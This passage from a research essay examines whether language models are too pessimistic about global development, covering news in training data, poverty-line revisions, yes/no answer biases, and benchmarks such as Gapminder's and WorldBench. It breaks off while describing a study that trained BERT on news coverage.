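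Even a small percentage of a training set can contain a lot of news. English FineWeb, a widely used open training set, has more than 15 trillion tokens. If 3.9% of that were news, it would come to about 585 billion tokens, or more than a billion articles of typical length. For comparison, *Infini-News* (2026) indexes 1.36 billion articles that Common Crawl's dedicated news archive collected between August 2016 and April 2026. Models have plenty of news to learn from, but how much it influences them relative to their other training data is an open question.

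News sites are increasingly using a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. Longpre and colleagues examined the largest sources in three training sets. Sites that fully barred at least one AI-related crawler held 3% of the news text from those sources in 2023 and nearly 45% by April 2024. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) found that 34.2% of news outlets barred OpenAI's crawler. The share was 55% among outlets with a record of high factual accuracy and much lower among hyperpartisan and unreliable sites. If crawlers respect these requests and companies don't obtain the articles some other way, newer models may train on a less reliable sample of the news. It is unknown whether that sample is also more pessimistic.

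Some of the news that models read may lean positive about conditions in the country that published it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, and governments today have much the same motive as Mussolini had to report good news about themselves.

### Reporting bias and how a model learns a rate

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Counting mentions in the New York Times, for example, would suggest that homicide kills many more Americans than heart disease. But a language model learns to predict the next word, not to count mentions, so its answer to a question about the leading cause of death depends mostly on how sentences on that subject tend to continue.

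Suppose a training set contains a million murder reports and a thousand sentences beginning "The leading cause of death in the United States is", of which 950 continue with "heart disease". A model that has learned this text well will give "heart disease" a probability of about 95% after those words. Adding another million murder reports would hardly change that, because very few of them contain the sentence. It appears in encyclopedias, official reports and scientific papers. Real models generalise across sentences instead of storing each one separately, so the murder reports could still have some influence, particularly on a statistic that few documents state.

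Developers can reduce the imbalance further. They usually remove duplicate pages, so a news agency's story that appears on 300 websites may remain in the training data only once or a few times. This doesn't help when many journalists write their own accounts of the same murder. Some developers also repeat the sources they value. For example, the training mixture for the Common Pile includes its scientific papers six times.

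News is more likely to mislead a model about the direction of a trend, because news articles do state directions. For example, a crime rate might rise in 8 years out of 20 and fall in the other 12, ending well below where it began. If newspapers printed five sentences about every rise and one about every fall, they would produce 40 sentences saying that crime rose and 12 saying that it fell. Every sentence would be true, but 77% of them would give the wrong direction for the whole period. A statistical report that gives the long-run change might add only a sentence or two. These numbers are invented, and a model could learn to connect each rise with its year, but the example shows how accurate reporting could make a model too pessimistic about a trend without distorting its estimate of the current level.

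News is only part of the training text, and ordinary language leans positive, according to a 2015 study by Peter Dodds and colleagues. They asked native speakers of ten languages to rate common words from sources such as books, newspapers, song lyrics and Twitter on a scale from sad to happy. In every source, the typical word was rated happier than neutral. A model that matched the average tone of its training text should therefore sound mildly cheerful, and the product pages and press releases in the table should make it more so. But the ratings apply to single words, and a sentence can report good news using a sad word, as "Child deaths have halved" does.

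## How can a test tell pessimism from other kinds of error?

Testing whether a model's answers are too gloomy requires asking it for figures and scoring them, because counting the news in its training set can't settle the question. The scoring takes some care, since several ordinary kinds of error can look like pessimism.

A signed error on the log-odds scale makes a good score. The calculation depends on whether the indicator counts a problem, such as hunger, or a benefit, such as vaccination:

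problem: signed error = log-odds(estimate) − log-odds(truth)

benefit: signed error = log-odds(truth) − log-odds(estimate)

A positive score always means that the estimate was too pessimistic. The score uses log-odds because a five-point miss is a much larger error for something rare, which percentage points would not show. Guessing 6% when the truth is 1% scores 1.84, while guessing 55% when the truth is 50% scores only 0.20. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the tester needs a rule for them, such as treating 0% as 0.5%. For quantities that aren't shares, such as the number of people killed in wars, the tester can use the logarithm of the estimate divided by the truth.

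### A gloomy average without any gloom

Suppose a model answers three questions. It estimates that a problem affects 20% of people when the true figure is 10%, which scores +0.81 (the odds are 2.25 times too high). It estimates that a benefit reaches 80% when the true figure is 88%, which scores +0.61. It estimates that another problem affects 60% when the true figure is 70%, which scores −0.44. The average is +0.33, and two of the three answers are too gloomy, so this looks like mild pessimism.

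But all three estimates lie between the truth and 50%, as we would expect from rescaling, which pulls uncertain estimates toward a middling value. A pessimistic model would have overestimated the problem whose true rate is 70%, but this one underestimated it. The table adds a benefit that reaches only 12% of people, and a second model whose estimates are all too pessimistic by about the same amount. All the numbers are invented.

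| Outcome | Truth | Rescaling model | Signed error | Pessimistic model | Signed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare problem | 10% | 20% | +0.81 | 17% | +0.61 |
| Common benefit | 88% | 80% | +0.61 | 80% | +0.61 |
| Common problem | 70% | 60% | −0.44 | 81% | +0.60 |
| Rare benefit | 12% | 20% | −0.61 | 7% | +0.59 |
| Average | | | +0.09 | | +0.60 |

The two models give clearly different answers on the common problem and the rare benefit, but they are almost impossible to tell apart on the rare problem and the common benefit. Most tests of development knowledge are made up of questions about rare problems and common benefits, so they would make both models look pessimistic.

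Testers can also pair each problem with a benefit that has about the same true rate, then average the two pessimism scores. Rescaling moves both estimates in the same direction, which counts as pessimistic for one and optimistic for the other, so the scores roughly cancel. Real pessimism still shows up in the average because it raises the estimate of the problem and lowers the estimate of the benefit. This works even if the model rescales toward 30% instead of 50%, as long as it rescales problems and benefits equally.

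To tell pessimism from rescaling, which pulls estimates toward 50%, a test needs questions about problems that affect most people. Rewording a question about a rare problem isn't enough. Asking what share of people live above the extreme poverty line, instead of below it, turns a rare problem into a common benefit, and rescaling makes both estimates look pessimistic. Higher poverty lines provide better questions. About 80% of the world's people live on less than roughly $30 a day, which is close to the British poverty line, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025). Rescaling might turn that into 67%, an optimistic error of −0.68. Just under half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, live on less than $8.30 a day, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news report on the World Bank's latest poverty study. Rescaling would hardly change an estimate of that share,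 so a large error in either direction would need another explanation.

A test also needs enough indicators to detect a lean. Suppose a model's signed errors average +0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across indicators. A researcher would need about 56 indicators to have an 80% chance of detecting the lean at the usual 5% significance level. With a dozen, the chance is roughly one in four.

### When the truth moves

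In June 2025, the World Bank replaced its extreme poverty line of $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices, with one of $3.00 in 2021 prices. Its count of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, according to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). Nobody had become poorer, and the new data showed that people at the edge of the world's poorest tenth could buy 16% more than the Bank had previously estimated.

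The count rose because the line rose faster than incomes. The Bank sets its line at the median of low-income countries' own poverty lines, converted into a common currency. Several of these countries had adopted better household surveys, which recorded more consumption, and had raised their own lines to match. The new median, from 23 countries, was Burkina Faso's $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. If the line had only kept up with inflation, it would have been $2.38, and Our World in Data calculates that about 540 million people would have been below it in 2024, instead of 817 million.

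The revision raised the estimated poverty rate by 1.5 percentage points for 2022 and by 6 points for 1990, so the present looks worse but progress since 1990 looks greater. The World Bank now estimates that 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between those years, up from its earlier estimate of 1.3 billion.

A model that learned the old rate for 2022, 9.0%, would score −0.17 against the revised rate of 10.5%. That is too small to call optimism, which suggests ignoring scores within about 0.2 of zero on this indicator. The later revisions, in March and September 2026, each change a model's score by about 0.03 or less. Testers can also score an older model against the poverty line it learned, because the Bank still publishes estimates in 2017 prices.

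### Old figures and recent reversals

Outdated knowledge makes a model look pessimistic about problems that have shrunk and optimistic about problems that have grown. According to Crónica Viva, the extreme poverty rate has not changed since 2019, so a training cut-off a few years ago should hardly affect a model's answer about it. A model that gives the 2005 figure is therefore more likely to be repeating old documents than to have an early cut-off.

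For food insecurity, the error is in the opposite direction. The share of people worldwide with moderate or severe food insecurity rose from 23% in 2014 to 30% in 2020, according to UN figures cited by Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan (2024). A model that gave the 2014 figure for 2020 would score −0.36, which is clearly too optimistic.

Extreme poverty is also rising in the region that the World Bank calls the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. An earlier World Bank update, quoted by the website Human Progress, put the rate in the Middle East and North Africa at 8.5% in 2022 and 9.4% in 2025. With Afghanistan and Pakistan included, the World Bank puts the rate at about one in eight. A model that still answers 9.4% could therefore look optimistic just because the Bank added two countries to the region.

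A tester can check whether a model is using old data by comparing its answer with the whole historical series to see which year it matches. If the model's figures for "today" match those of about 2014 on both improving and worsening indicators, it is probably using old data. If it overstates extreme poverty and also puts food insecurity in 2020 at 40%, well above any earlier figure, old data can't explain both errors.

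### Which poverty measure is right?

Naming the poverty line in a question makes clear which answer is correct, but the line may still not measure the right thing. If the World Bank's series is too optimistic, a model's differing answer might reflect accurate information.

Hickel and colleagues argue that the series is too optimistic because the Bank compares currencies by their general purchasing power, and people with enough money by that standard may still be unable to afford necessities. They prefer to compare incomes with the local prices of food, shelter, clothing and fuel. By this measure, extreme poverty rose during the 1990s and stood at about 17% in 2011, less than six points below its level in 1980. The number of extremely poor people grew from 1.01 billion to 1.20 billion. In the Bank's data, the rate fell from 43% in 1981 to less than 10%. The same three researchers repeated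 their criticism after the line rose to $3.00, in *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s?* (2025).

The rival measure also depends on debatable choices. Its figure for 2011 comes from the economic historian Robert Allen's work, which Francisco Ferreira criticised in the World Bank's *Global poverty today, the 1908 winter in St. Petersburg, and ‘controversy bias’*. Allen often used rents from poor districts of large cities, although most extremely poor people live in the countryside. To allow for the cost of living in a cold climate, he compared what workers in St Petersburg spent in 1907–08 with what cotton-mill workers in Bombay spent in 1921–22.

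The choice of diet affects the poverty line most. If the diet covers calories, protein and fat, the line averages $1.88 a day across 14 developing countries, almost the same as the World Bank's line at the time, $1.90. Adding the recommended vitamins and minerals raises it to $2.63, and many more people count as poor. Ferreira prefers the Bank's method, which uses the poorest countries' own definitions of poverty.

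Hickel and colleagues acknowledge that joining Allen's figure to an earlier series may have affected the trend after 2008. If the earlier series is instead extended by assuming that food prices rose in line with other prices, poverty falls from 21.2% in 1990 to 12% in 2015, though they doubt that assumption. Their case against steady progress is therefore stronger for the 1980s and 1990s than for this century. Progress over two centuries is less disputed. Our World in Data illustrates it with estimates by Moatsos, one of the Bank's three critics, which put three-quarters of the world in extreme poverty in 1820.

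Other critics accept the Bank's income data but want a much higher poverty line. The economist Olivier Sterck shows that at $2.15 a day, the poverty rate fell from 38% in 1990 to 8.5% in 2024. At the higher lines that some researchers propose, the rate has fallen only slightly and the number of poor people has risen. Lant Pritchett and Martina Viarengo, for example, propose $21.50 a day, which is roughly the income at which you could be 90% confident that a household has electricity, clean water and its own toilet, that its children finish primary school, and that none of them is malnourished or has died before the age of five.

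Three World Bank economists reply in *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* that a low line directs attention to the people in greatest need. Raising it to $30 would shift attention toward countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, where the largest shares of the population have incomes just below that level. They don't insist on exactly $3, since any line is partly arbitrary. The Center for Global Development's *What Do We Want Out of Poverty Measures?* (2026) concludes that no single measure can do everything, which seems right, since a line for directing aid need not describe a decent life.

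A test of models doesn't have to resolve this dispute, but it should avoid questions whose answers depend on it. "Did extreme poverty fall during the 1990s?" is a bad question, because it fell by the Bank's measure and rose by the rival one. "Is the share of people in extreme poverty lower than in 1980?" is safer, since both measures give the same answer, though they differ greatly on the amount.

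### Models that just prefer "no"

A model may also look pessimistic because it favors "yes" or "no" when unsure. For example, a model that knows nothing about child mortality and defaults to "no" will seem pessimistic when asked whether child mortality has fallen and optimistic when asked whether it has risen.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found a tendency to answer "no" in four models, including GPT-4o. For each model, they sorted questions by whether it knew the answer, had a wrong answer in memory or lacked the relevant knowledge. They then asked each question in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other offering two options that meant the same as "yes" and "no". When the models lacked the relevant knowledge, they leaned further toward the negative answer in the yes/no format than in the two-option format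 in 24 of 28 comparisons. The effect was weaker when the models had an answer in memory, even a wrong one.

Giving the models a relevant document or the option to answer "I don't know" generally reduced the lean, but asking them to reason step by step usually made it worse. The finding matters most for obscure indicators, where news coverage is also most likely to mislead a model, so a gloomy "no" could come from either the lean or the news coverage.

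Models don't always lean toward answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. In English, rephrasing either-or questions as yes/no questions raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of what it means. But when Braun asked whether they disagreed with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement, all five answered "no" less often than their either-or answers implied. That looks more like a lean toward disagreeing than a preference for the word "no". The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

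Even in English, some newer models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether something that will "probably" happen "might" happen. They subtracted each model's accuracy when "no" was correct from its accuracy when "yes" was correct, so a model that always answered "yes" would score +1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25, GPT-5.4-mini −0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 +0.10 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 +0.73. They switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models may do better in normal use.

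Small changes in wording had large effects in the same study. Sonnet answered 79% of questions correctly when they began with phrases like "Is it incorrect that", but only 18% when they began with phrases like "Is it not correct that". Many people would also hesitate over the second wording. The effect of leading questions varies by model. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which covered 45 models, adding "right?" to a statement changed how often models agreed with it by between −32 and +32 percentage points, so a tester can't apply the same correction to every model.

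Asking each question in both directions helps distinguish pessimism from a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether an action was wise and whether it was unwise or a mistake. Some models, including three from Google's Gemma family, said "yes" to "wise" 19–36% of the time and "yes" to the reversed questions 75–90% of the time, so they were consistently cautious. Three Qwen models and one GLM model mostly answered "no" to both, so their low rate of "yes" answers to "wise" was not evidence of caution.

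The same check works for pessimism. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether child mortality has fallen, and also 80% of the time when asked whether it has risen. Its answers are pessimistic 80% of the time on the first question and 20% on the second, an average of 50%. A test that asked only the first question would have made the model look strongly pessimistic.

A reversed pair of questions can still miss a bias in how a model answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten recent models, varying the question's direction, the order of the options and their labels. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when Huang reversed the yes/no questions. But when A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured the option that affirmed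 whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Finding no bias with "yes" and "no" therefore doesn't rule out bias with lettered options.

Huang still got a usable measure of each model's view by averaging over both directions, and numerical ratings varied much less across wordings than forced choices did. But Huang's questions were moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, and in Huang's analysis the format matters most when a model is nearly undecided. It should matter less for a well-known statistic, which fits what Song and colleagues found. Asking for a number avoids the words "yes" and "no". Three-option questions, like those Gapminder uses to grade chatbots, also avoid them, but they need shuffled options and wrong answers on both sides of the truth.

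### What a decisive test needs

- At least 50 or so indicators, which the researchers choose before seeing any model's answers. Asking the same question a thousand times doesn't add to this number. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but still treated the dilemmas as the sample.
- Rare and common problems, along with benefits that have similar true rates, so that rescaling cancels out.
- Indicators that have recently worsened as well as ones that have improved.
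- A year and an exact definition in every question, and a margin of error at least as wide as recent revisions to the data.
- Numerical answers wherever possible. Any yes/no question should come with its opposite, and the tester should average the two.
- Versions with and without an "I don't know" option. The option exposes guesses, but Song and colleagues found that it also led models to abandon some correct answers.
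- To show that news is the cause, models that differ only in the news they trained on.

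## Do models make the same factual mistakes as the public?

Models mostly don't make the same mistakes as the public, at least on questions about global development. The largest test uses facts that people generally get wrong, and every model in it did better than random guessing, which people usually don't. If the models had simply absorbed the public's misconceptions, they would have failed too. They still make some mistakes, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether those mistakes lean toward pessimism.

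Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* explains how Guohua Zheng, Fredrik Wollsén and Ola Rosling ran this test of language models. They took 365 questions about the UN's development goals and other global issues from a collection of more than 1,500. Each question has three options, graded as correct, wrong and very wrong.

They also wrote 108 templates for asking a question, such as a request to put the answer on a museum poster. Combining every template with every question gives about 39,000 prompts per model. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, to 0.01, close to the minimum. If a model answers the same question differently in two templates, the wording is therefore probably the reason. They added no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, given before the user's question), so each model ran with its defaults.

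Three models then graded the responses: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each judge labelled a response correct, wrong, very wrong or indecisive, a category for error messages, equivocal replies and replies that don't address the question. A label counted if at least two judges chose it. If all three disagreed, the response counted as indecisive. The score for each question leaves indecisive responses out:

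correct rate = correct answers / (total answers − indecisive answers) × 100%

Suppose a model gives 81 correct answers, 18 wrong ones and 9 indecisive ones. The correct rate excludes indecisive answers, so it is 81/99, or 82%, although only 75% of all the responses were correct. A model with 27 correct answers, 3 wrong ones and 78 indecisive ones would score 90%. Excluding indecisive answers makes sense if the aim is to find false beliefs, since declining to answer isn't one. But the score can overstate how often a user would get the right answer.

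The judges come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also have models in the test, while Alibaba, Meta and xAI have models in the test but no judge. A judge might be lenient toward a model from its own company. The risk seems small, because the judges only compare each response with a fixed answer, and a lenient verdict needs a second judge's vote. The risk is larger for vague responses, where a judge has to decide whether a hedged reply counts as an answer.

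### The waste question

One of the questions asks whether North America generates around 14%, 28% or 42% of the world's waste. The correct answer is 14%. When Gapminder asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rephrase the correct answer for a museum poster, the model chose 42%, the "very wrong" option. When Gapminder asked it to pick the most correct option and describe in three steps how it reached its answer, the model chose 14%.

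So Gemini could produce the right figure but didn't always. Gapminder attributes the difference to context, and a museum poster may well call for a striking number. But the second prompt also asked for reasoning, which alone could have improved the answer. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking for a poster with reasoning and a plain answer without it.

The example also shows that a "very wrong" answer isn't necessarily too pessimistic. Overestimating North America's share of the world's waste doesn't make the world look worse, because the question isn't about how much waste there is. A critic of American consumption might find 42% gloomier, while someone worried about waste in poor countries might find it reassuring. The error also doesn't have to come from the news. A model that rescaled a true 14% halfway toward 50% on the log-odds scale would estimate 29% and choose the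 "wrong" option, though the rescaling would have to be much stronger to produce 42%.

### What the scores show

Gapminder publishes the results as an interactive chart and an open dataset. *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, an undated student project based on the dataset, found that all the models seemed to be right at least half the time and that OpenAI's o3 did best. Random guessing would get 33% right on average, and with 365 questions, a guesser's score would rarely differ from that by more than about five points, so even the weakest models clearly did better than guessing.

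*Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a resource page from the school WAB, dates a round of tests to the start of 2025 and reports that the chatbots "far outperformed humans" but still had some misconceptions. Gapminder must have added results later, because the student project includes o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out that spring. Those models are now well over a year old, so the scores may not reflect how current models perform.

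Newer models weren't always better. In the student project, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 4 Sonnet, and there were large jumps between successive versions of Google's Gemini. Some of the differences could come from the templates. One that mentions Wikipedia seemed to produce more correct answers than one that mentions cleaners, and Gapminder doesn't seem to have used the Wikipedia template with every model. A fair comparison would include only the templates that all the models received.

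The human scores need more caution because Gapminder deliberately chose questions that people get wrong. Suppose a person and a model each know 60% of a large set of facts, independently of each other. On a test made up of only the questions the person got wrong, the person would score 0% and the model 60%, even though they know the same amount. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to measure how much more models know than people.

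However, choosing questions this way helps reveal shared mistakes. If the model in this example had learned the person's errors, it would also score close to zero. On Gapminder's 2017 test, people got only 18% of the answers right. A model with the same misconceptions should score about as badly, but none of the models scored that low.

Models may have done well partly because the answers were in their training data. Gapminder has promoted its questions for years, and books, reviews and school websites reprint them. A model that learned about girls' schooling from a review of *Factfulness* has still learned the fact, but from text written to correct the public's error. Its score would then be weaker evidence of how accurately it answers questions about indicators that Gapminder has never publicised.

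Newer evidence from outside Gapminder is limited. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) reports that paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude all correctly answered that fewer than 1% of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The group Just Facts ran that test to look for political slant, not pessimism.

### Which way do the remaining errors lean?

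An average score doesn't show whether a model consistently gets the same questions wrong. A model could score 80% by answering every question correctly in four templates out of five, or by always answering 292 questions correctly and always getting the other 73 wrong. Only in the second case would it have consistent misperceptions. Gapminder's chart can distinguish the two cases because it plots the correct rate for each question, but it doesn't show whether wrong answers were too pessimistic or too optimistic.

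Because the dataset lists the three options for every question, someone could label each wrong answer as too pessimistic or too optimistic. They would then need to compare the number of pessimistic errors with the number expected from random choice. If most of the wrong options are too pessimistic, as they were in Gapminder's 2020 survey, even a model that picked at random would make mostly pessimistic errors.

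When the "wrong" and "very wrong" options are on the same side of the truth, the choice between them could also be informative. A model that is guessing should choose them about equally often, and one that is rescaling slightly should prefer the nearer one. A firm preference for the farther one would be harder to explain without a false belief. The dataset also records how many people got each question wrong, so a researcher could check whether models and people fail most often on the same questions. If they did, that would be better evidence of a shared source than the average scores are, although some questions might be hard for both for unrelated reasons.

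Until someone does this work, we can conclude from the benchmark only that models don't share most of the misconceptions Gapminder has found in people. They may still share a few, mostly gloomy ones.

### Larger errors about poorer countries

Gapminder mostly asks about the whole world, for which there is often a single well-known figure. Figures for individual countries are a harder test because they appear in fewer documents. Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including maternal mortality, unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. They measured each error as the difference between the model's answer and the true figure, divided by the larger of the two.

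The models in *WorldBench* were less accurate about poorer countries. Their average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. An error of 0.46 means that either the model's answer or the true figure is nearly twice the other. All 15 countries with the largest errors were low-income, and all 15 with the smallest were high-income. The best of the 20 models had an average error of 0.19, while most were near 0.4.

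These errors don't show direction, so an answer that halves a country's maternal mortality counts the same as one that doubles it. The larger errors about Africa could come from training text that covers it mainly through wars and famines, or from having too little training text about it to produce accurate answers. Even with direction recorded, several of the 11 statistics, such as population and the share of land used for farming, couldn't reveal pessimism, because a higher figure is neither good nor bad.

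Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text about a country matters, but they point out that the World Bank publishes its figures for rich and poor countries alike, so publication alone evidently isn't enough for a model to recall a number. The 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank were no more accurate than usual, with an average error of 0.465. Letting a model from the company Cohere search the web cut its error from 0.416 to 0.231 and almost removed the gap between rich and poor countries.

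Another early study does give some information about direction. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) studied individual places rather than countries. They gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of about 2,000 populated locations and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9 on subjects such as infant mortality. They then compared the models' ranking of the places with the ranking in the data, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect match.

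For infant mortality, the correlation ranged from 0.68 for Llama 2 to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo. Averaging over GPT-4 Turbo's possible ratings, instead of taking the most likely one, raised its correlation to 0.85. The models' ratings were therefore a good guide to where infants are most likely to die. The most visible errors were optimistic, as the models ranked infant mortality too low in South and South-East Asia.

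That is one of the few directional findings about models and a development indicator, and it points away from pessimism. But rankings can't show whether a model is pessimistic about the world as a whole. A model that estimated every country's infant mortality at twice the true rate would still rank the countries correctly. And if a model ranks some countries too low, it has to rank others too high, so the ranking errors always sum to zero.

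Manvi and colleagues found a more troubling pattern when they asked the same models to rate the residents of each place on qualities that no statistics measure, namely how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working they were. The models tended to give lower ratings to places with worse socioeconomic conditions, with correlations of up to 0.70 between the ratings and infant survival. For infant mortality itself, the models had published figures to learn from. This difference fits the idea that the general tone of the training text matters most when few documents state an answer. But the study didn't examine the training text, and old prejudices in books or on web forums could have the same effect as news.

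Later tests by country cover other subjects. *TiEBe* (2025) tests whether models recall notable events and compares their accuracy with each country's income, schooling and level of development. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' accuracy about social norms with the level of development in 85 societies. Its main measure of error first subtracts the average amount by which a model is too high or too low for a society. This suits a study of whether models know which norms differ, but it removes the overall bias that a test of pessimism would need to measure.

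### The autism study

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that models rated myths as true more often than people did, the opposite of Gapminder's result. The study tested 178 people in Spain and three models, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, on 28 statements about autism. Eighteen were myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and ten were true (two of them repeats). The error rate was 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people. Among the models, GPT-4 had the lowest error rate (41.6%) and Gemini the highest (48.7%).

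Most of the myths make autistic people's lives or abilities look worse than they are. Although autism isn't a global trend, the result, if it held up, would be evidence that models can learn a common and gloomy misconception from text. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel argue that the models did learn the myths this way. They say the models handled myths that the scientific literature has plainly debunked well, such as the claim that screens cause autism, but did worse on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives. They suggest that people can correct such myths through experience, which models lack. About 20% of their respondents had a close relationship with an autistic person.

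However, the published figures are inconsistent. The paper lists the share of people who agreed with each statement. On average, 22% agreed with a myth and 28% failed to agree with a true statement, which gives an overall error rate of about 24%, not the reported 36.2%.

The 36.2% is much closer to the average share of people who agreed with a statement, true or false, which was 37% over the 26 statements. If the paper's "error rate" measures agreement, somebody who knew all the answers would have an "error rate" of about a third, from agreeing with the true statements. The models' higher figure might then partly reflect better knowledge. This is a guess. The models' results for each statement would settle it, but the paper doesn't give them.

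The scoring also seems to treat hedging differently for people and models. People answered on a five-point scale, and only a 4 or 5 counted as agreement, so a person who chose the middle option didn't count as believing a myth. The models' answers were averaged as percentages of agreement, so a model that cautiously gave a myth 40% agreement would add 40 points to the total, while a cautious person would add nothing. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel note that Claude tended to avoid blunt statements, so this difference could affect its score.

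The sample makes the comparison harder for the models, since almost nine in ten respondents had a university degree. A comparison with the general public might have favoured the models even if the figures were right. The study isn't good evidence that models are more prone to myths than people, but it is a reason to test subjects other than development statistics, particularly ones where a published number doesn't settle what's true.

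### Predicting a mistake without making it

A model can also give a figure that doesn't match the facts because it was asked what other people believe, which is easy to confuse with a misperception of its own. "What share of people live in extreme poverty?" and "What share do most people think live in extreme poverty?" have different correct answers, and a well-informed model should give a higher number for the second.

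*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested this ability in 125 countries. A survey of nearly 130,000 people had asked whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and what share of people in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed only 43% were. The average underestimate across countries was 28.7 percentage points.

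Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict what people in each country believed. One version of the prompt gave only the country's name. Other versions added the true share of willing people and information about age, education, religion, income, inequality and climate. For Argentina, for example, the full prompt included the true share, 62.2%, and the models had to estimate what share Argentines thought were willing. In the survey, Argentines underestimated the true share by 24.1 points, so the right answer was about 38%.

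| Model | Predicted average gap, full prompt (actual: 28.7) | Correlation with actual gaps | Average error, name only | Average error, true willingness added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 points | 0.77 | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 points | 0.67 | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 points | 0.60 | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 points | 0.15 | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

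Claude was about as accurate as a statistical model fitted to the survey data. In the full version, the prompt included the true figure, so Claude must have been predicting the public's error rather than repeating it. If it had predicted that people were well informed, it would have answered 62% for Argentina, the true figure, and missed the public's answer by 24 points.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini tended to make this mistake. With the full prompt, GPT-4o mini's predicted gap was 13.3 points too small on average, and the average size of its errors was 13.2 points. The corresponding figures for Gemini were 14.5 and 14.8 points. Because the two figures are nearly equal for each model, almost all the errors must go in the same direction. Both models consistently overestimated how much support people perceive around them, so their view of the public was too optimistic.

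The version with only the country's name is harder to interpret. A model could give the right answer by predicting that people underestimate support for climate action, or by underestimating that support itself and predicting that people estimate it correctly. GPT-4o mini's error rose from 9.0 to 13.8 points when the prompt included the true willingness, which is consistent with the second explanation but also with a model that copies too much from any number in the prompt. Asking each model directly how many people are willing to contribute would have separated the two, but Powdthavee and Geiger didn't do so.

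The models might also have seen the survey, which came out in 2024. Powdthavee and Geiger think the models relied on the data in the prompt and little on memory, because attaching one country's data to another country's name changed the errors by less than one point. All four models predicted less accurately for countries with lower incomes and less internet access, much as *WorldBench* found for facts.

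Models can take on other people's misperceptions in more detail. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) had models answer as invented Democrats and Republicans, and found that personas given backstories by its method misjudged the other party in much the same way as real partisans. A forecaster who asks a model to play an ordinary voter should want those errors. They become a problem if a user mistakes the character's answer for the model's best estimate, or if a prompt unintentionally evokes a character. The museum poster may have done something like this to Gemini.

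Models can also fail to use facts they have learned. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT generate samples of imaginary Americans. The samples matched the real population on sex and average age but contained far too many Black and highly educated people, even though GPT had accurate knowledge of the real shares. Similarly, the models that Manvi and colleagues tested rated population density in Africa and India too low, although they could state the populations of those areas when asked. A model might therefore answer every question in Gapminder's benchmark correctly and still write a scenario with the wrong poverty rate, if nothing in the task prompts it to recall the figure.

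## Does giving a model news change its beliefs?

Models do better than the public on Gapminder's questions, but that doesn't show how news affects them, because nobody knows how the same models would have answered without it. To find out, researchers have to give a model news and see what changes. News can enter a model's training, which changes the model, or its prompt, which affects only the current conversation. Models also summarise and rewrite news for human readers, and may make it gloomier or milder.

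### Training on news

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) took copies of BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, and trained each one on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. A week's coverage averaged 384 articles, and each copy was trained on it 20 times. Google, which released BERT in 2018, had trained it only on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so its original training data included no online news.

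They then turned questions from Pew Research Center surveys into sentences with a gap. One sentence asked for a word to describe closing most businesses during the outbreak, and the possible answers were "necessary" and "unnecessary". Each answer got a score:

score = probability of the answer after training on news / probability before

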